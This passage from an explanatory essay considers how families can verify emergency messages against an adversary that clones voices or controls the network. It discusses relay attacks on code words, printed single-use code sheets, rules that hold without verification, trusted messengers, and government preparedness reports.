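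### Relaying the answer

An adversary who controls the network can get the answer from the daughter herself, and so does not need to know the code word. Security engineers call this a relay attack, and *Complexity of distance fraud attacks in graph-based distance bounding* (2014) explains it with a puzzle from the 1970s. A little girl who may know nothing about chess plays two grandmasters by post, taking white against one and black against the other. She copies each grandmaster's move into the other game. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so she must either win one game or draw both.

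The adversary can treat the mother and daughter in the same way:

1. It rings the mother in the daughter's voice and the daughter in the mother's voice.
2. The mother asks for the family phrase. The adversary puts the same question to the daughter.
3. The daughter gives the right answer, and may be reassured that her mother thought to ask.
4. The adversary passes the answer to the mother, who now believes she is speaking to her daughter.
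5. The daughter says that the north road is open and her parents should leave. The mother hears that it is closed and they should stay indoors.

*Multichannel protocols to prevent relay attacks* (2010) describes the same pattern between machines, with attackers passing the question and the reply along unchanged. Thieves use it to steal cars. *Protocols*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that a keyless car unlocks when it detects its key nearby. One thief holds a relay device near the owner's front door while another device sits beside the car, and the car responds as if the key were next to it. The thieves don't have to break the key's encryption. Anderson links these devices to a 56% rise in car theft in Britain in 2017, after years of decline.

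Engineers can limit such attacks by timing the reply, since a radio signal takes about a microsecond to travel 300 metres and a detour adds a measurable delay. People can't do this by ear. If the daughter takes two seconds to remember the phrase, a radio signal could circle the world about 15 times in that time (author's calculation).

Questions about shared memories and Rabhi and colleagues' CallShield have the same weakness. The code word is even weaker after one use, because the adversary has heard it and can call the mother next time without involving the daughter.

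### A printed sheet of single-use words

The family can close this gap by making the secret word carry the message. They draw up a sheet on which every word stands for one complete instruction and nobody uses any word twice. Part of the daughter's sheet might look like this:

| Row | "Come home" | "Stay put" | "Go to your aunt's" | "I am safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | walnut | ferry | copper | blanket |
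| 2 | tunnel | pepper | violin | ladder |
| 3 | saddle | orchid | hammer | kettle |

The mother has an identical copy. During a call she picks an unused row at random, such as row 2, and asks for a word from it. The daughter wants her parents to stay where they are, so she says "pepper". Her mother finds the word in row 2, follows the printed instruction and ignores anything in the call that contradicts it. They then both cross out the whole row.

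An adversary on the line hears "row 2" and "pepper". To change the instruction to "come home", it would need to say "tunnel", which nobody has spoken aloud. If the family drew the words at random from a list of 2,048, the adversary has about one chance in 2,000 of guessing correctly, and a wrong guess would expose it. If it tried this on a million families, it would succeed with about 490. Putting two words in each box would reduce the chance to about one in four million (author's calculation).

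A sheet with only "yes" and "no" would fail, because the adversary could change the question and pass on a genuine answer. The mother has to choose the row herself; otherwise, the adversary could trick the daughter into giving a word in the afternoon and play it to her mother that night. The parents also need their own sheet for messages to the daughter.

Once a code has been used, it has to stay crossed out permanently. Anderson describes an early prepaid electricity meter in South Africa that checked only whether a code differed from the previous one, so customers could buy two cheap codes and alternate between them forever.

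Telegraph users had a similar problem, because an operator could read or alter any message. Commercial codebooks let one word stand for a whole phrase, and in the Federal Reserve's codebook of 1921 "hypocrisy" meant the President. From the 1870s, senders also added secret test words that changed over time to prove that a telegram was genuine. These precedents make the household sheet plausible, but they involved trained clerks working at desks and do not show how well a frightened family would manage.

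Unlike digital signatures or safety numbers compared in person, the sheet still works if the adversary controls both phones. The mother reads the meaning from paper, so nothing on her screen can change it. The family would have to make the sheet by hand, perhaps with dice and a printed word list, because a compromised computer or printer could keep a copy. They would also have to keep it away from phone cameras.

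Preparing the sheets takes some work. With five messages and 20 rows, two people need 100 words for each direction. A family of four has six pairs, so giving every pair its own sheets would take 1,200 words (author's calculation). Everyone must carry the right sheets, and a visitor who photographs them can pose as any family member until the family replaces them.

The sheet also covers only a few messages. The daughter can tell her parents to stay put, but not that police have closed the bridge and left the lane by the mill open. Adding more instructions makes the sheet slower to search.

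The adversary can still block every call or let through only the instructions it likes. It can also deceive the daughter. If she has seen a forged bulletin about the north road, she will choose "stay put" in good faith, and the sheet will not reveal her mistake.

### Rules that need no verification

Some rules protect a family whether or not a message is real. For example, a family might decide never to send money on the day someone asks for it by phone. The FTC notes that scammers always insist on immediate payment, while most genuine requests can wait. British banks' Take Five campaign also urges people to pause. The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* reports that in a survey of more than 3,000 people for Starling Bank, 8% said they would send whatever a caller asked for even if the call seemed strange. This suggests that families need to agree on the rule in advance.

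The rule works even if the adversary controls both phones, because nobody has to judge whether the call is genuine. It fails when waiting is dangerous. Suppose the couple could check the gas warning properly in ten minutes, and that each minute of delay in a real leak would be as bad as two wasted evenings. Checking first would then be as bad as wasting 20 evenings if the leak is real, while leaving at once would waste one evening if it is not. They should check first only if they think the chance of a leak is below about 5%, assuming the road is safe (author's calculation).

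They can sometimes avoid the choice by checking while they act. One could load the car while the other asks the neighbors. It also helps to start with the step that would do the least harm if the message is false. During Hawaii's missile alert, people who went into a basement first and looked for news from there would have lost less than an hour.

A family can also agree on what to do when no message gets through at all. They might decide that if the daughter cannot reach her parents for three hours, she will go to her aunt's house and wait. The adversary then has no message to forge or block. But a fixed plan can be wrong for the emergency, for example if there is an accident at a chemical plant next to the aunt's house, and an adversary who has read about the plan can trigger it by cutting off the family's communications.

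### Going to look, and sending someone

Direct observation is the strongest check on anything nearby. The couple can see from the window whether there is fire or flooding. They could find out in a gas leak whether people closer to the plant are coughing or whether emergency crews have arrived. A wrong guess about where it is safe to look could kill them, so observation is better for checking an all-clear from a distance than for checking an alarm.

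Meeting the daughter in person lets the household confirm whether she is safe and what she saw, but not anything she learned from her phone. If she is too far away, a neighbour could carry a note, with a word from the printed sheet to show it is genuine, as on a call. The best messengers are people who were travelling anyway, such as a bus driver who has just come down the north road and knows more about it than anyone in a studio.

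Radio broadcasts can reach listeners without telephone or internet lines, and a simple receiver has no software for an adversary to take over. But many local stations depend on those lines to carry programmes from the studio to the transmitter, and on the telephone to find out what is happening. Listeners who live near the station can at least go there and ask.

Amateur radio operators can talk directly to each other across a town or between continents. Their equipment does not prove who is speaking, and anyone can use another operator's call sign in a cloned voice. International rules also forbid operators to hide the meaning of messages sent between countries, which makes a secret code sheet awkward to use on the air. Amateur radio is still useful because an adversary would have to transmit from within radio range to jam or imitate operators, and others could try to locate the transmitter.

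A printed newspaper is too slow to warn a household about a gas leak, but it is more useful during a coup or an election. Once the copies are on people's doorsteps, nobody can change them or show each reader a different version. But the journalists may have relied on forged calls, and printing plants usually receive their pages electronically, so someone from the newsroom would have to check a printed copy against the pages the editors approved.

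People can question an official who appears in a public square, and a deepfake cannot yet imitate someone in person. Those who know the mayor by sight can confirm to the others who she is. She may still be repeating what she heard through the same compromised channels, as the police in Maplewood did in 1938, and in some emergencies people should not gather in a crowd.

The table brings these judgements together. "Works" means that a family who used the check properly would usually discover a false message.

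| Defence | Flooding | Seized channel | Network control | Device control | What the judgement rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringing a known number | Works | Works | Fails | Fails | Real fraud cases |
| Family code word | Works | Works | Fails if relayed | Fails if relayed | Reasoning |
| Question about a shared memory | Works if the answer is private | Works if the answer is private | Fails if relayed | Fails if relayed | Reasoning |
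| Keys compared in person | Works | Works | Works unless blocked | Fails | Security analysis, tests of users |
| Printed single-use words | Works | Works | Works unless blocked | Works unless blocked | Reasoning, telegraph precedents |
| Meeting face to face | Works | Works | Works | Works | Everyday experience |
| Direct observation | Nearby events | Nearby events | Nearby events | Nearby events | Real false broadcasts |
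| Known messenger | What they saw | What they saw | What they saw | What they saw | Reasoning, experiments on retelling |
| Local radio | Works | Works if a different outlet was seized | Uncertain | Uncertain | Real broadcasts, reasoning |
| Amateur radio | Works between people who know each other | Works between people who know each other | Uncertain | Uncertain | Reasoning |
| Print | Works slowly | Works slowly | Uncertain | Uncertain | Reasoning |
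| Official in public | For those present | For those present | For those present | For those present | Real cases |

A check that works may still verify only part of what the couple need to know. Meeting their daughter proves that she is alive, but it doesn't show whether their street is safe, which depends on the wind and the valves at the plant.

### News that travels by acquaintance

A household can see for itself only what happens on its own street. Without telephones or the internet, people would have to learn about the rest of their town by passing news between neighbours, relatives and colleagues who recognise each other.

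The IFRC (2026), the international federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, writes that local people are often the most trusted voices when harmful information spreads, and that many communities now form online around shared interests, whereas most once formed around a place. An adversary who controlled the network could cut an online community's members off from each other or speak for them. People who already meet in person, such as a choir that rehearses in a church hall, could still do so.

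But people trust their friends partly out of loyalty, so errors also spread easily between them. In 2019, WhatsApp rumours about the stability of Metro Bank, a British lender, led customers to withdraw money, though the bank was solvent. The rumours could spread without an outsider impersonating anyone. Seger (2026) argues in *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* that they were credible because the bank's share price really had been falling.

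Retelling also damages accurate reports. In the 1940s the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had one person describe a picture to another who could not see it, who then described it to a third, and so on. About 70% of the details were lost after five or six retellings. If each person in a chain has a 10% chance of garbling an instruction, it will get through two people intact 81% of the time and through five people 59% of the time (author's calculation). Shortening the chain helps a lot, and a written note helps more, because the messenger does not have to remember the message.

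A useful note would name the person who saw the event, give the place and time, and separate what that person saw from what they had heard. Otherwise, six neighbours who watched the same forged bulletin will look like six witnesses to the event. Someone who receives the note can try to reach that witness, or a second one who stood somewhere else.

Infiltrating such a chain is harder than infiltrating a network because the adversary needs people on the ground. If 200 agents were scattered at random through a town of 10,000 (2% of the population), a chain of five people would have about a 10% chance of including at least one (author's calculation). A better-informed adversary would target the few people whom everyone consults. It might not need agents at all, since an honest neighbour fooled by a forged call from his sister will sincerely repeat the lie, and his good reputation will make it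 more believable.

Closed groups have a different weakness in that they can reject true information. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, which describes an earlier report by Seger and colleagues at Cambridge, warns of insular online communities that reject information challenging their views. Neighbours who believe only each other would resist an outside forger, but they would also ignore a stranger bringing a true warning from the next town. People with friends in several groups can help by bringing in corrections and vouching for them.

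### What governments could prepare

In January 2026 the British think tank Demos, with the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), published *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report on such emergencies. Four months earlier, 30 experts from industry, universities and government had worked through invented crises, mapped how each would unfold and looked for places where a government could intervene.

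In one scenario, false reports and deepfakes of trusted financial figures cause a run on the banks. In a second, fakes that blame a minority community for a far-right chemical attack provoke violence. In a third, nobody can rely on digital records in court. In the fourth, which comes closest to network control, a foreign technology power uses its hold over digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

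Seger lists seven areas for governments to work on:

- local and regional news
- media and information literacy
- proof of where recordings and data come from
- cybersecurity and digital infrastructure
- management of the risks from AI
- crisis procedures for online platforms
- the government's own emergency planning, which should cover failures of information as well as physical disasters

Local news matters because it can report on the streets where people live, and because officials are sometimes slow to issue a statement that households could check for a signature. Seger gives the example of Southport in July 2024, where official information about a violent attack was delayed, invented stories about the attacker's identity spread in its absence, and riots followed.

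CETaS also wants the British government to have a crisis plan specifically for AI disinformation (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*).

These recommendations are expert judgement. Seger writes that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during the pandemic and events resembling the Southport riots. That is encouraging, but a fair assessment would also count the predictions that did not come true. Most of the seven areas are also designed for a country whose communications still work. Platform procedures cannot help the couple if the adversary controls their connection to the platform, and a local newspaper helps only if its reporters can gather and deliver news by some other route.

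A Young Foundation report comes closer to planning for a failure of the phone lines. According to New Start, it recommends clearly identified local places where people can get information, training and safety, and emergency exercises designed with communities. People would need to know these places before an emergency, because an adversary could announce a false one during it. A drill with the phones switched off would show how long news takes to cross a town and how much of it arrives intact. It could also test whether families can use printed code sheets, which would replace some of the reasoning here with evidence.

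Who staffs these places also matters. Seger reports that only 43% of Britons consider the government trustworthy, and Wilton Park's *Communicating the threat* discusses distrust of political messengers and rebuilding trust from the local level up. A head teacher or a pharmacist might persuade people who would dismiss a minister. They would still need accurate information to pass on, so the emergency services would have to send people to them with first-hand reports.

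A government can also tell people in advance which reports to disbelieve. Sweden mailed households a booklet in 2018, and a new edition in 2024, saying that if another country attacked, any report that resistance was to end would be false. Swedes who remember this can reject a video of the prime minister surrendering without checking whether it is fake, whoever controls the channel. The drawback is that they would also disbelieve a real order to stop fighting.
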